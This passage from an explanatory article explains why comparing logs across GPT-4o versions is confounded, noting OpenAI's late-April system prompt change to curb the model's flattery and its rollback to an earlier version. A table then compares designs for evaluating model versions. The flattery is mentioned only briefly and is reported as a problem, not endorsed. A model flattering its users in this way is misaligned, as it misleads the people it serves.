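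OpenAI's later changes would also have misled anyone comparing logs. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Within five days, users had encountered two versions of GPT-4o, the newer one under two system prompts.

### The designs compared

The table lists the main designs for comparing two model versions, beginning with adjustment from logs.

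| Design | Effect it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs adjusted for the first message and account data | Total effect, if no confounder is missing | Users may differ in ways that no record captures |
| Replay of first messages | Effect on the first reply | Misses behaviour that emerges later |
| Replay of later turns | Effect on one reply, given a history that the old model helped write | The new model's own conversations would have gone differently |
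| Continuation with simulated users | Total effect on simulated users | Simulated users may not react as people do |
| Random assignment by conversation | Total effect within a conversation, for people who use both models | Memory and habits carry over between models |
| Random assignment by user | Total effect of being given one model for the length of the test | Needs more people, some of whom switch or leave |
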